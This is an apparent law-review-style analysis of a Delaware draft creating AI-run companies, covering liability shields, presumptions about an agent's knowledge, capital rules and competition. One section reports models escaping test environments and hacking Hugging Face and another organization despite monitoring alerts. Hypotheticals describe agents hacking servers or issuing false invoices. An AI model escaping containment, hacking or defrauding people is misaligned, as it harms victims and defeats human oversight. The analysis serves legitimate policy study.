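The draft uses "willful" more broadly than ordinary speech, where it means deliberate. A violation also counts as willful if the person committing it "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. Suppose an owner has its AIC collect debts without a required license because the owner never checked whether one was needed. The owner may have broken the law willfully without knowing it was breaking any law.

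The drafters seem to have taken this formula from consumer law. Delaware's Consumer Fraud Act uses nearly identical words to define when a violator owes the state a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and another consumer chapter of the Delaware Code uses them too. The drafters could have copied a narrower definition from *Delaware Code Title 6. Commerce and Trade § 2510E*, reproduced on FindLaw, under which a violation is willful only if the violator had actual knowledge.

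The wider definition is bad for careless owners, especially in the AIC draft, where it removes a liability shield and the resulting debt has no stated limit. In the consumer statutes, it leads to a penalty with a fixed maximum.

The wide definition also helps the plan's defenders. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield exists "only for participants that follow the rules," and the definition brings the draft closer to that description. An owner that has applied to the sandbox should know the sandbox's rules, so if it used its AIC to break them, the violation would usually be willful.

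The definition leaves open whose knowledge counts. "The person committing the violation" could be the owner, the AIC or even the agent, since the draft counts the manager as a person. This matters because it would be much easier to prove what an agent knew than what its owner knew.

### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If a human manager lied, the victim's lawyers can read the manager's emails and question the manager under oath. If an AI agent made the false statement, the company could argue that software doesn't know anything and that no human at the company knew about the statement.

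Section 81-103 removes most of that defense. Subsection (e) presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains, or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training." Subsection (f) presumes that the agent intended everything it did or directed someone else to do, as well as the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

Suppose the agent selling scheduling software assures a clinic that the software encrypts patient records, while its own setup files show that it does not. A court would presume that the agent knew the truth and intended the clinic to rely on the false assurance, so the clinic would not have to prove what happened inside the model. Because the manager is legally the AIC's agent, the company would be responsible for the false assurance. The company could presumably try to rebut the presumptions, though the draft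 doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

The presumption of knowledge could make nearly every violation by an AIC willful. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, including statutes and court opinions, so an agent built on one can derive a lot about what the law forbids.

Neither presumption applies to the member who owns the AIC. After proving fraud against the AIC, the clinic would still have to show that the owner used the AIC to commit it. The clinic could argue that an owner uses its AIC for everything the AIC does, since the company exists to pursue the owner's goals. But then the owner would be liable for almost all of the agent's wrongdoing, and the protection from vicarious liability would have very little effect. A court would more likely require evidence about the owner itself.

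The agent's log could supply some evidence. The owner, as the AIC's member, may read any record the company keeps, and so can always find out what the agent is doing. But the draft does not expressly require the owner to look. It defines "knows" and "has notice" but not "should have known," and its test for notice depends on the facts a person already has, which are few if the owner never reads the records.

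### An owner that orders a fraud

Suppose a firm called Harbor LLC owns an AIC that sells office supplies, and Harbor's director tells the agent to bill customers for goods they never ordered. Harbor loses its liability shield because it used the AIC for fraud. The director is personally liable too, as in any other company, and could face prosecution.

An AIC is poorly suited to this kind of crime because it produces so much evidence. In addition to the signed logs, the sandbox chapter counts everything an agent receives as input or creates as output as a "record", and participants must keep their business records for at least two years after leaving the program. A wrongdoer can give a human accomplice the same order in person without leaving such records.

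A more careful wrongdoer would avoid giving the order. The member may change the agent's abilities and training without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of the agent stays accurate. Harbor could train the agent to maximize the money it collects, with no penalty for complaints or refunds, and wait for it to learn that false invoices work. The customers would then need to show that Harbor intended this result, or at least noticed it and continued. Their best evidence might be that Harbor read the complaints and rewarded the agent for the same behavior again.

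Even if the customers succeed, the exceptions make only "the member" liable, and the member is Harbor, not the people who own it. The AIC's public certificate would name Harbor, but Delaware does not require an LLC to name its owners in its public formation papers. Those owners also have limited liability. To make them pay, the customers would have to prove that the owners took part in the fraud or persuade a court to pierce Harbor's veil as well.

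People can already stack one LLC on top of another, so the AIC did not create this problem. But stacking weakens the supporters' promise that each AIC would have a visible owner. The law could require an applicant to reveal who ultimately owns and controls it, and could make those people liable when they direct a fraud through the member, but the draft does neither.

### A careless owner whose agent breaks the law

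In July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Casar, Ramirez and other members of Congress wrote in a 2026 letter seeking hearings from the House speaker that OpenAI had meant to test a model without internet access, but the model reportedly escaped by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. The hacking lasted for days. OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

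OpenAI had received a warning weeks earlier, on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general later served the company with an investigative subpoena (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which the state attorney general runs, has also served one (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

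A year earlier, after a long review, Attorney General Kathy Jennings had decided not to object to OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice described the outcome as securing "action on safety" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The AIC draft would put the attorney general on the Sandbox Committee, so the office would help screen companies like those it now investigates.

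A subpoena is a demand for information and does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. The incident did not involve an AIC, but it shows what a court might have to decide if one were involved.

Suppose an AIC sells market research. Its agent gets stuck on an assignment and breaks into another firm's servers to find the answer. The owner, a Delaware corporation, did not ask for the break-in or know about it. The hacked firm has a good case against the AIC, because the draft presumes that the agent knew what it was doing and intended the foreseeable damage. The case against the owner is harder because the owner did not use the AIC to hack anyone, so the lawbreaking exception probably does not apply.

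The purpose exception might make the owner liable. An AIC may have only a lawful purpose, so no valid statement of purpose could authorize hacking. The victim could therefore argue that the hacking was outside the statement, and that the owner is liable if it should have known about the hacking and allowed it to continue. The owner would answer that the statement describes a line of business, and that the agent was doing market research, which the statement permits, by illegal means. If every illegal act were outside the statement, the drafters would hardly have needed a separate exception for willful violations.

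The text can support either reading, and an owner's liability depends heavily on which one courts adopt. Under the victim's reading, owners could be liable for any crime by their agents that they should have noticed and stopped. Under the owner's reading, the purpose exception mainly applies to companies that move into a different business, such as a research firm whose agent starts trading stocks. An owner could also limit this exception by writing a broad statement of purpose. The statement must be reasonably detailed, but the member may amend it at any time. Broadening it would not expand what the Sandbox Committee had approved.

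Even on the victim's reading, the owner's liability would depend on what warnings it had. If the owner received an alert like the one on June 27 and let the agent keep running, the victim could argue that the owner allowed what followed. The owner could reply that odd messages on its own network gave it no reason to expect an attack on someone else's. An owner that never installed a monitoring tool would have received no alert at all. The "should have known" standard is meant to keep people from benefiting from that kind of ignorance, but it will do so only if courts expect owners to monitor their agents.

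The victim could also bring an ordinary negligence claim, which § 81-302(c) appears to leave open. Casar and colleagues asked what "potential negligence" had led to the recent incidents and wrote that Anthropic had failed for months to detect three cases of its models leaving a test environment and hacking another organization. An owner could use this in its defense. If the companies that build these models can miss an intrusion for days or months, a small business that rents an agent might persuade a jury that reasonable monitoring would not have caught its agent's intrusion either.

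### A developer that owns an AIC run by its own model

When an AI developer owns an AIC that its own model manages, the draft shields the developer only as the company's owner. A victim could still sue the developer as the model's maker if it designed the model unsafely, or knew about a dangerous tendency and failed to warn anyone. The protection from vicarious liability would not apply, because such a claim concerns the developer's own conduct.

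Alabama is already investigating OpenAI as a maker of AI products. Attorney General Steve Marshall announced that the state is looking into whether the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke state law. That question would be the same if OpenAI had owned an AIC.

Being liable as a maker may mean little in practice, because courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product or how far its maker must protect strangers. New laws could change this. HB 306, a separate Delaware bill on chatbots, includes strict liability, under which a business can be liable even if it was not careless. CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, opposed the bill partly for that reason. A House Democrat has proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems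 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Under § 81-302(c), owning an AIC should not exempt a developer from such a law.

The exceptions to the owner's shield may also be harsher for developers than for other owners. A shop that rents an agent can plausibly say it didn't know the agent might hack someone, but a court would expect a developer to have read its own test results.

A developer could reduce that risk by having one company in its group build the model and a subsidiary own the AIC. The builder would still be exposed to liability as the model's maker. But § 81-303(d) depends on what the member knew or should have known, and the subsidiary, as the member, could claim that it never saw the test results. It might still lose, since a reasonable owner would ask for the results before putting the model in charge of a company.

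Investigators can get around such divisions when they want documents. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines "OpenAI" to include six named entities and their parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates, so one part of the group can't withhold a document on the grounds that another part holds it. But the definition doesn't make the companies liable for each other's acts. Delaware's drafters could address this by attributing to the member whatever its affiliates know about the agent.

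### Screening applicants

An applicant would have to disclose every criminal conviction, civil judgment, investigation, sanction and enforcement action involving itself or its "key personnel" in any jurisdiction. State officials would consult the relevant agencies and could ask whether those agencies had investigated or penalized the applicant. This should catch repeat offenders who apply under their own names.

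It would miss people with no record, and it could miss someone with a long record who forms a new LLC and hires respectable people to run it. The draft doesn't define key personnel or expressly require the applicant to name its owners, although officials may request more information. They would also have little time to investigate, because the secretary of state must finish the review, including the consultation with agencies, within ten business days.

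A criminal record would not automatically disqualify anyone. The committee must decide whether the applicant understands its innovation and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting counterparties. These criteria mostly test competence, so a competent fraudster could meet them. The committee could probably still reject a convicted fraudster, since the draft allows no appeal from its decision.

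The applicant must also swear that it can shut the agent down, and must describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity. The draft does not require a demonstration, though the committee could ask for one. A demonstration would screen out applicants without a working off switch. It would not help much in a case like OpenAI's, where the staff considered stopping the evaluation and decided against it. The switch might also fail to stop an agent that has escaped onto other people's computers.

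The screening could also fail after admission if the owner sells the company. The company chapter lets a member transfer its entire interest to any eligible buyer and does not mention the committee's consent. The buyer takes on the seller's obligations. Under the sandbox chapter, only an approved applicant can be a participant, so an unscreened buyer would presumably have to stop the test. The draft should say this explicitly, because buying an admitted AIC would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the background check.

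### Suspending and dissolving an AIC

The secretary of state, or someone the secretary designates, could suspend or expel a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. This would require only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant had done, or was about to do, something on a list of forbidden acts. The list includes crimes, deceptive trade practices, activity outside the statement of purpose or the approved application, and anything harmful to the interests of Delaware or its residents. The participant could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but the draft provides no further appeal.

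This power is stronger than the plan's supporters have described. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, but the draft would also let the secretary order a dissolution without going to court first.

The power may not fit cases where an agent acts unprompted, because it depends on what "the sandbox participant" has done, and the participant is the owner. After a break-in like the market research firm's, the owner could argue that it had done nothing wrong. The secretary could reply that the owner was running a test that harmed people, which would probably be enough. If not, the secretary, the attorney general or a creditor could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC because the company's own activities were unlawful. The court could also order a milder remedy.

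Officials would depend on the owner for much of their information. Participants must report adverse events and data breaches and file periodic reports, but these could be incomplete if the owner is dishonest or has not kept track of what its agent did. Officials may demand the agent's records at any time, but the draft does not require them to check the records regularly.

Expulsion also doesn't bar the people involved from applying again. If the same firm or its key personnel reapplied, they would have to disclose the earlier sanction. A new firm with different managers would not have to disclose it, even if the same investors owned the firm.

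## Whether people harmed could collect compensation

People who win a judgment against a company can collect only what the company can pay. If a court awards the clinic patients $2 million from an AIC that has $100,000, they will go unpaid for most of the award. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring each AIC to hold enough capital. How well that works depends on how much capital is required, which nobody has set yet, and on whether the owner must add money after a disaster.

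### Why a right to sue may be worth little

Economists call a person or company that cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment proof." Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such parties have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, and the victims bear the other $70,000. Shavell's example was a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

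In a simple version of the model, *x* is what a person spends on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm. Society does best when the person minimizes *x + p(x)h*. But a person whose assets, *y*, are smaller than the harm minimizes *x + p(x)y*. Each dollar of care then saves that person less than it saves society, so they spend too little.

According to Shavell, the problem is milder under negligence law because someone who takes proper care owes nothing. People with very few assets will still find it cheaper to be careless.

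Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, began with a company that has a single shareholder, most realistically another company. An AIC in the sandbox would have this structure. They argued that limited liability leads such an owner to spend too little on preventing accidents and encourages too much investment in hazardous industries. They proposed making shareholders pay any tort damages that the company cannot cover.

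Critics replied that the capital markets would defeat any such rule, and that courts would struggle to collect from shareholders in other states and countries. Both objections are weak for an AIC because it has one owner and no publicly traded shares. By becoming a member, the owner also consents to be sued in Delaware over the AIC's business.

A better reply is that uncompensated victims seem to be rare, perhaps because insurers and others who deal with companies restrain them. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that the available evidence could not settle whether the benefits of limited liability for torts outweigh its drawbacks. But insurers can restrain only the companies that buy insurance, and the AIC draft makes insurance optional.

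In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, Glynn proposed considering a company's top officers as defendants instead. This would not help people harmed by an AIC, because its top manager is software.

### Customers and strangers

Hansmann and Kraakman would have kept limited liability for debts that arise from contracts, because people who contract with a company can assess the risk beforehand and decline to deal with it. A clinic considering an AIC's scheduling software can ask to see the company's accounts, demand a guarantee from its owner, or buy from someone else. The clinic's patients can do none of this, and may not learn that the AIC exists until thieves have their records.

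In *An Economic Analysis of Limited Shareholder Liability in Contractual Claims* (2014), Cheng rejected the argument that a chance to negotiate justifies limited liability. He favored unlimited liability for contract claims against closely held corporations, which have few owners.

The AIC draft partly supports his doubts. An AIC must tell its customers that it has liability shields, but not how much money it has, and the proof of capital that its owner gives the state is not a public record. A hospital chain could insist on seeing the AIC's accounts before signing a contract, but a two-doctor clinic might have to rely on what the AIC told it, unless the Sandbox Committee used its power to require more disclosure.

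The Delaware House of Representatives draft defines "counterparty" in a way that limits tests to dealings with entities. Read literally, the definition excludes ordinary consumers and even a self-employed plumber who never formed a company. Anyone hurt by a test that followed this rule would therefore be a bystander or someone connected to a business customer, such as its patient or employee.

An owner that willfully broke the sandbox rules by having its AIC sell to consumers could lose its liability shield. A consumer harmed as a result might then have a better claim against the owner than a patient whose clinic bought from the AIC legally.

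The drafters may not have intended to exclude consumers. They require an AIC to tell each counterparty how to report "a consumer protection matter" to the attorney general, which is odd if no counterparty can be an individual. If a later version allowed individuals to be counterparties, they would receive the required warnings but would also be bound by the rules on where customers must sue.

The draft has fewer safeguards for bystanders than for counterparties. An applicant has to describe the risks to people who are not counterparties, but the committee only has to decide whether the plan would protect counterparties if the test failed. If a test does fail early, the participant must report what it did to make sure no counterparty was harmed. The draft therefore gives the most protection to businesses that chose to deal with the AIC, though they can usually protect themselves better than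 strangers can.

### The capital test

Section 81-102(1) has five parts. An AIC is adequately capitalized on a given date only if it:

- can continue as a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business;
- has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in;
- can pay its debts as they come due in the ordinary course of its activities;
- has total assets greater than its total liabilities, including contingent liabilities, plus the minimum capital amount; and
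- has cash and cash equivalents at least equal to the minimum capital amount.

A contingent liability depends on an uncertain event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. Cash equivalents are safe, easily sold securities that mature within three months.

This is a stricter test than other Delaware companies face. As Shavell noted, the state sets no minimum capital requirement for new corporations.

But the secretary of state would set the minimum capital amount, and the draft contains no figure or formula for it. It also doesn't specify whether every AIC would have the same minimum. A single figure could be far too low for a company that handles medical records and needlessly high for one that designs logos, where it would mainly add to the cost of starting the business.

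Hansmann and Kraakman thought fixed minimums would usually have this problem, because regulators lack the information to set a suitable level for each business and the risks change with technology. They pointed to a line of cases about New York taxi companies that carried only the minimum insurance the state required. That minimum typically covered a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident, but courts still refused to make the owners pay the rest.

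The second part of the AIC test could help people who are harmed collect compensation, since "sufficient capital" should be a larger amount for a dangerous business than for a safe one. It is also the vaguest part, and a judge might have to decide years later how much was sufficient.

Delaware has a reason to set the minimum low. Hansmann and Kraakman warned that if a state's company law controlled tort liability, Delaware would have a strong incentive to cap it at, say, $5,000 per tort. The state would collect the fees while victims elsewhere bore the losses. Patibanda-Sanchez, the current secretary of state, has promoted the AIC partly as a source of revenue. But her office would take much of the blame if an underfunded AIC caused a disaster.

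The minimum can also be too high. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the best requirement is lower than the greatest harm a business could cause, because a higher one keeps out some businesses whose benefits exceed their expected harm. Even a well-chosen minimum would therefore leave some victims without full compensation.

### A $20 million accident

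Suppose the secretary sets the minimum at $1 million. An AIC that schedules appointments for a hospital chain has $3 million in assets, including more than $1 million in cash, and $1.5 million in debts. Its agent then makes the same mistake with patient records as in the clinic example, and the AIC becomes liable for $20 million of harm.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $3 million | $3 million |
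| Total liabilities | $1.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Minimum capital amount | $1 million | $1 million |
| Threshold that assets must exceed | $2.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Assets compared with threshold | $0.5 million above | $19.5 million below |

Before the harm, the AIC passes the asset test by $500,000. Afterward, it needs slightly more than an additional $19.5 million to exceed the threshold.

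If nobody adds money and all the creditors rank equally, they would share $3 million to cover $21.5 million of claims. The patients would get about 14 cents for each dollar they were owed, or $2.8 million in total. If the original $1.5 million was a loan secured by the AIC's assets, the lender would collect first, and the patients would get 7.5 cents for each dollar.

That lender could be the AIC's owner. The owner must put in enough cash at the start to meet the capital test, but the draft does not stop it from lending the company more, and it can collect as a creditor in a liquidation. Hansmann and Kraakman identified this kind of borrowing as worsening the incentives under limited liability. Courts can rank an owner's loan behind other claims when the owner has abused the arrangement, but the patients would have to ask for that and win.

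Shavell's problem also applies here. If the accident had a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm was $200,000, but an owner that could lose only its $1.5 million stake faced an expected loss of $15,000. The owner would therefore have had no financial reason to spend $50,000 to eliminate the risk, even though that was far less than the expected harm.

The shortfall might look smaller while the lawsuit was pending, because the draft gives no method for valuing a contingent liability. If an accountant treated a one-in-four chance of owing $20 million as a $5 million liability, the AIC would be $4.5 million below the threshold.

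### Whether the owner must make up the shortfall

If the AIC also passed the other four parts of the test when its agent moved the records, the owner has no vicarious liability for the move under § 81-303, and ownership alone does not make it liable for the company's debts.

But § 81-402 requires the owner to make more contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized." Section 81-403 makes the owner liable to the AIC for those contributions and lets the AIC's creditors enforce the obligation. So even if the owner doesn't owe the patients $20 million directly, it might owe the AIC $19.5 million, which the AIC would then have to use to pay them.

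The patients would ask a court to apply these words literally. The AIC is below the threshold, so the owner "must" bring it back up, and the draft sets no limit on what that can cost. If the owner paid, the company would have $22.5 million, enough to cover all its debts and still hold its $1 million minimum. The owner would have contributed $19.5 million, and its stake would have fallen from $1.5 million to $1 million, for a total loss of $20 million. The owner would therefore bear the whole cost of the accident, as Hansmann and Kraakman wanted.

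The owner would argue that the duty is narrower, and that a member must keep the business properly funded for its normal operations but does not have to pay for a catastrophe. The best support for this is § 81-303(a), which protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise." Making the owner contribute the amount of a judgment looks a lot like indirect liability by way of contribution. The literal reading would also be hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's comparison, in Spotlight Delaware, of the AIC to an ordinary LLC.

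The patients can answer the first point that the clause shields the owner only from liability based solely on being a member, while their claim would rely on a separate duty to fund the company. The owner could reply that it has this duty only because it is a member.

A court would probably look for a way to limit the literal reading, since it leaves so little of the liability shield. That limit would be hard to find in the text, because neither § 81-402 nor § 81-403 distinguishes a $400,000 shortfall caused by poor sales from a $19.5 million shortfall caused by an accident.

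Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list a failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the shield, which makes the literal reading easier to defend. They may have meant an owner that gave its company too little money from the start, but their description would also fit an owner that refused to contribute after an accident.

The literal reading would support Lipton's doubt that an AIC protects its owner as intended, while the narrow one fits Baker's complaint that the shield is too generous. Which reading is right matters greatly for Comer's objection. If the literal reading is right, an AIC's owner is worse off than the owner of an ordinary LLC, and people with large claims could collect in full from any owner rich enough to pay, so few companies would choose to form an AIC. If the narrow reading is right, patients in this example would recover only a small part of their losses unless they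 could prove that the owner was negligent or came within one of the exceptions.

An owner might also try to escape the duty by dissolving the AIC the day after the accident. A company that is closing down is not a going concern, so it cannot be adequately capitalized however much money it has. The owner would argue that there was no longer anything to "keep" capitalized. The patients would answer that the owner already owed the money by then. The draft provides that the duty survives the *member's* dissolution but does not mention the AIC's.

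The draft also leaves unclear when the patients could sue to enforce the duty. It lets "a creditor" do so without defining the word, and a court might require the patients to win a judgment against the AIC first. The owner could use the delay to move its own money elsewhere, though courts can reverse some transfers meant to cheat creditors.

Creditors would have few alternatives. In *CML V, LLC v. Bax* (2010), the Court of Chancery restated the rule that creditors of an insolvent corporation can sue its directors on the corporation's behalf for breaching their duties to it. An AIC's owner owes the company similar duties of loyalty and care. But § 81-702 lets only the member, meaning the owner, sue in the AIC's name, so enforcing those duties would apparently require the owner to sue itself. Creditors could ask the court to dissolve an undercapitalized AIC or order some other remedy, and a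 receiver appointed to close the company might be able to pursue the owner.

The legislature could settle the main question by stating whether the duty covers liability for harm. As a compromise, it could cap the duty at, say, five times the minimum capital. In the example, that would give the creditors another $5 million and let the owner know its exposure in advance.

### The company that owns the company

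Even if a court adopted the literal reading, the patients might not be paid. Sandbox applicants must be entities, so the $19.5 million claim would be against a company whose own owners have limited liability. If Harbor LLC owned the AIC and had $2 million, the AIC's creditors could collect at most $2 million from Harbor, however rich Harbor's investors were.

An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized itself, which would screen out empty shells. But the definition of adequate capitalization was written for AICs, so the committee would have to adapt it and make sure that an applicant did not count the same cash for both itself and the AIC it planned to fund. After admission, the draft requires the owner to keep the AIC capitalized but does not expressly require it to keep itself capitalized. So Harbor could pay its spare cash to its investors while business was good, within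 the limits that apply to any LLC.

If the AIC's creditors drove Harbor into bankruptcy, the AIC would automatically lose its only member and have to dissolve. Harbor would still owe the contribution, because inability to pay does not excuse it, but the patients would compete with Harbor's other creditors for whatever was left.

An owner could also sell a risky AIC to a buyer with less to lose, and the draft does not make clear whether the seller would remain liable. Hansmann and Kraakman called such buyers "high rollers," people with enough money to take over a dangerous business but not enough to pay for the damage it might do. They thought minimum capital rules could discourage them but would work better alongside owner liability than in place of it.

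Their example was the hazardous waste industry, which in the 1970s had many small firms with little capital. A 1976 federal law required waste firms to have minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law extended liability to the owners and operators of waste sites. Afterward the industry had fewer, larger and better-funded firms. The AIC draft adopts a capital requirement like the 1976 law's, but it protects owners from vicarious liability when the company meets it. The owner's money would be at risk again only under the literal reading of the contribution duty.

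### Payouts, reimbursement and insurance

An AIC can also distribute assets to its owner before anyone sues. The owner or the agent may decide to do this, as long as the AIC remains adequately capitalized afterward. The hospital scheduling company could have paid out nearly $500,000 the day before the accident, provided it kept enough cash and still met the rest of the test. Over several profitable years, an AIC might pay its owner much more than it ever kept.

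An owner that knowingly takes an excessive payout must return the excess. That rule would not apply if the agent approved the payout and the owner did not know it was improper. The contribution duty could still make the owner put the money back, because an excessive payout leaves the AIC short of capital, which the owner must then replenish.

The AIC must indemnify its owner, and the exceptions to that duty do not cover contributions the owner was legally required to make. Read literally, this would let an owner that lost a suit and contributed $19.5 million ask the AIC for the money back. A court would almost certainly refuse, since repayment would make the duty to contribute pointless, but the drafters should add contributions to the exceptions.

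An AIC may also advance the owner's legal fees if the owner promises to repay any fees it was not entitled to. If the owner is a thinly funded LLC, it may be unable to repay them, leaving less money for the patients to collect.

Insurance could give victims a source of money that neither the owner nor creditors can take. The draft permits an AIC to insure itself and its member but doesn't require it to, and companies with few assets have little reason to buy coverage. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of the premium to cover losses that someone else would otherwise bear.

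Compulsory insurance would force the owner to consider more of the harm. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance the person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law required $500,000 of coverage, the person would pay a $5,000 premium instead.

How insurance affects safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. If it can, it can charge careless ones more. If not, insured customers have less reason to be careful, and Shavell found that a minimum asset rule may then work better. An insurer could learn a lot from an AIC's signed log about what the agent had done. Predicting what the agent might do in an unfamiliar situation would be harder, and insurers might respond with high prices or broad exclusions.

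The draft already allows the Sandbox Committee to attach conditions when it approves an application, so the committee could require insurance case by case. A company handling medical records would be an obvious candidate for this requirement.

### Deadlines and courts

Some AICs would probably close soon after their tests, but harm can take longer to appear. Someone might use a stolen medical record to commit fraud years after the company that lost it has closed.

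When an AIC closes, it can write to people it knows have claims and set a deadline at least 120 days after they receive the notice. Anyone who misses the deadline loses the claim. If the AIC rejects a claim that arrived on time, the person has 90 days to sue. These deadlines do not apply to liabilities that were still contingent at dissolution or to claims based on later events.

The AIC can limit other claims by publishing a single notice in a newspaper that circulates in Delaware. People then have three years to sue, whether or not they saw the notice. A patient in Oregon almost certainly would not see it. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote that states commonly allowed three to five years for claims after a company dissolves, and that many hazards stay hidden for longer.

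The agent's log, the best evidence, might disappear even sooner. An owner could lawfully delete it after the two-year retention period for business records, while patients still had time to sue, unless a lawsuit was already likely. The legislature could fix this by making the retention period and the time allowed for suing match.

People who sue in time can collect from the AIC's remaining assets, and from its owner up to the amount the owner received after dissolution. This rule doesn't cover earlier payouts. The AIC may also ask the Court of Chancery to decide how much it should set aside for future claims, and the court can appoint someone to represent victims who haven't been identified yet. Once the AIC has set aside that amount, those victims cannot pursue its other assets, so they may not be fully compensated if the court's estimate is too low.

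Customers must take their disputes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without juries and could interpret the contribution duty expertly. But a clinic in Texas with a $6,000 claim might spend more on suing there than it could recover.

The draft is less clear about bystanders. It gives the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute "in connection with" a sandbox transaction and does not limit the rule to the parties. An AIC could therefore argue that a patient's claim is connected with the clinic's purchase and belongs in Chancery, but this generally would not help it against patients who sued in another state.

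## Whether the program would lock out competitors

A high capital requirement would help people like the clinic patients collect from an AIC, but it would also make one harder for a small firm to start. Comer's competition objection is about that cost and the state's power to choose which firms to admit. The draft gives officials enough discretion to favor some firms, but most of the barriers it spells out are low, and a company that the Sandbox Committee rejected could usually run the same agent through an ordinary LLC.

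### Who would gain and who would lose

Comer alleges that the program would protect wealthy investors and exclude their rivals, but it could protect those investors without excluding their rivals.

The program would probably give people who invest in an AIC's owner protection they could not get from an ordinary company. The owner of a well-funded AIC would not be vicariously liable for what the agent did, which would make the owner a safer investment. But these investors need not be wealthy or have anything to do with AI. A family trucking firm that rented an agent to handle invoices could own an AIC and get the same protection as a large AI developer.

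AI companies would also gain as suppliers, because every AIC needs an agent and its owner may want software to supervise that agent. Norm Ai, which helped design the framework, sells AI compliance software, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Such a seller would normally want the state to admit as many AICs as possible, since each is a potential customer. It would profit from a restrictive rule only if the rule steered participants toward its product.

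The program would lock out a competitor only if the competitor wanted something the program offers, couldn't get it, and had no good substitute. Suppose two startups, Alder and Birch, have each built an agent that finds warehouse space for businesses. Delaware requires a license to broker property for others. The committee admits Alder and excuses it from the licensing rule, but rejects Birch, which has to employ a licensed broker for $90,000 a year. Birch can still do business, but with a large expense that Alder doesn't have.

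If the agents designed logos instead, neither startup would need a license. Birch could put its agent in charge of an LLC and lose only the AIC's extra liability protection and the legal certainty that software can be the manager. Nay's argument that several states already allow AI-run companies is therefore a good reply to the lockout objection, but it also weakens the case for creating the AIC.

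### Getting admitted

The Delaware House draft opens the program to any corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC formed in Delaware. A company from Ohio could qualify by setting up a Delaware subsidiary, which takes a short filing. The draft sets no minimum size, age or revenue for applicants. It also doesn't limit the number of participants or how many AICs one company may own, so a large firm could apply for a dozen. Each new use of an agent needs its own application.

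The committee's criteria mostly concern competence, and the draft doesn't require it to rank applicants or to reject a good application because it has already approved another. Approval requires a majority of all ten voting members, which is six votes. If only six members attended a meeting, a single "no" vote would block approval.

Those criteria would not keep out a competent startup, but other provisions might. Section 8005(b)(3) lets the secretary of state or the committee add "any other requirement" for eligibility. Either could require two years of experience running commercial agents, for example, which would sound prudent but exclude most new companies.

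The committee could also choose when applications close. It might reasonably close them early, because a firm that joined late would have little time for its test before the program ended. But an early deadline would favor companies that already had an agent, a lawyer and a testing plan when the program opened. Companies that helped design the program would be more likely to have all three.

The definition of "innovation" could also shut out rivals, because it covers the use of an AI agent to conduct business "in a novel manner." If Alder's warehouse agent was novel in January, officials might tell Birch in May that its nearly identical agent was not. The first company in each line of business could then have the program to itself. The drafters probably did not intend this, since running a brokerage with an AI agent would still be novel compared with how brokers normally work. Adding a sentence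 stating that one approval does not make later applications less novel would solve the problem.

The committee could take up to 90 days to decide on an application, though the longest extension requires the applicant's agreement. The draft doesn't specify what happens if the committee misses the deadline, so an applicant could be left waiting. A rejected applicant could not appeal. Officials could therefore exclude a particular company fairly easily if they wanted to, but nothing in the draft requires or encourages them to do so.

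### Exemptions from state rules

The exemptions are the clearest advantage of admission. Under § 8006(g), the order approving an application must list the specific laws, regulations and licensing requirements that the participant may ignore during its test. Companies outside the program would still have to follow them.

The committee may grant some or all of the exemptions an applicant requests, but no others. This rewards companies with good lawyers. If Birch got into the program without noticing that a second license applied to its business, it would not be exempt from that license, even if Alder was. The draft doesn't require that participants in the same business get the same exemptions. Birch might not know what to ask for, because Alder's application would not be a public record.

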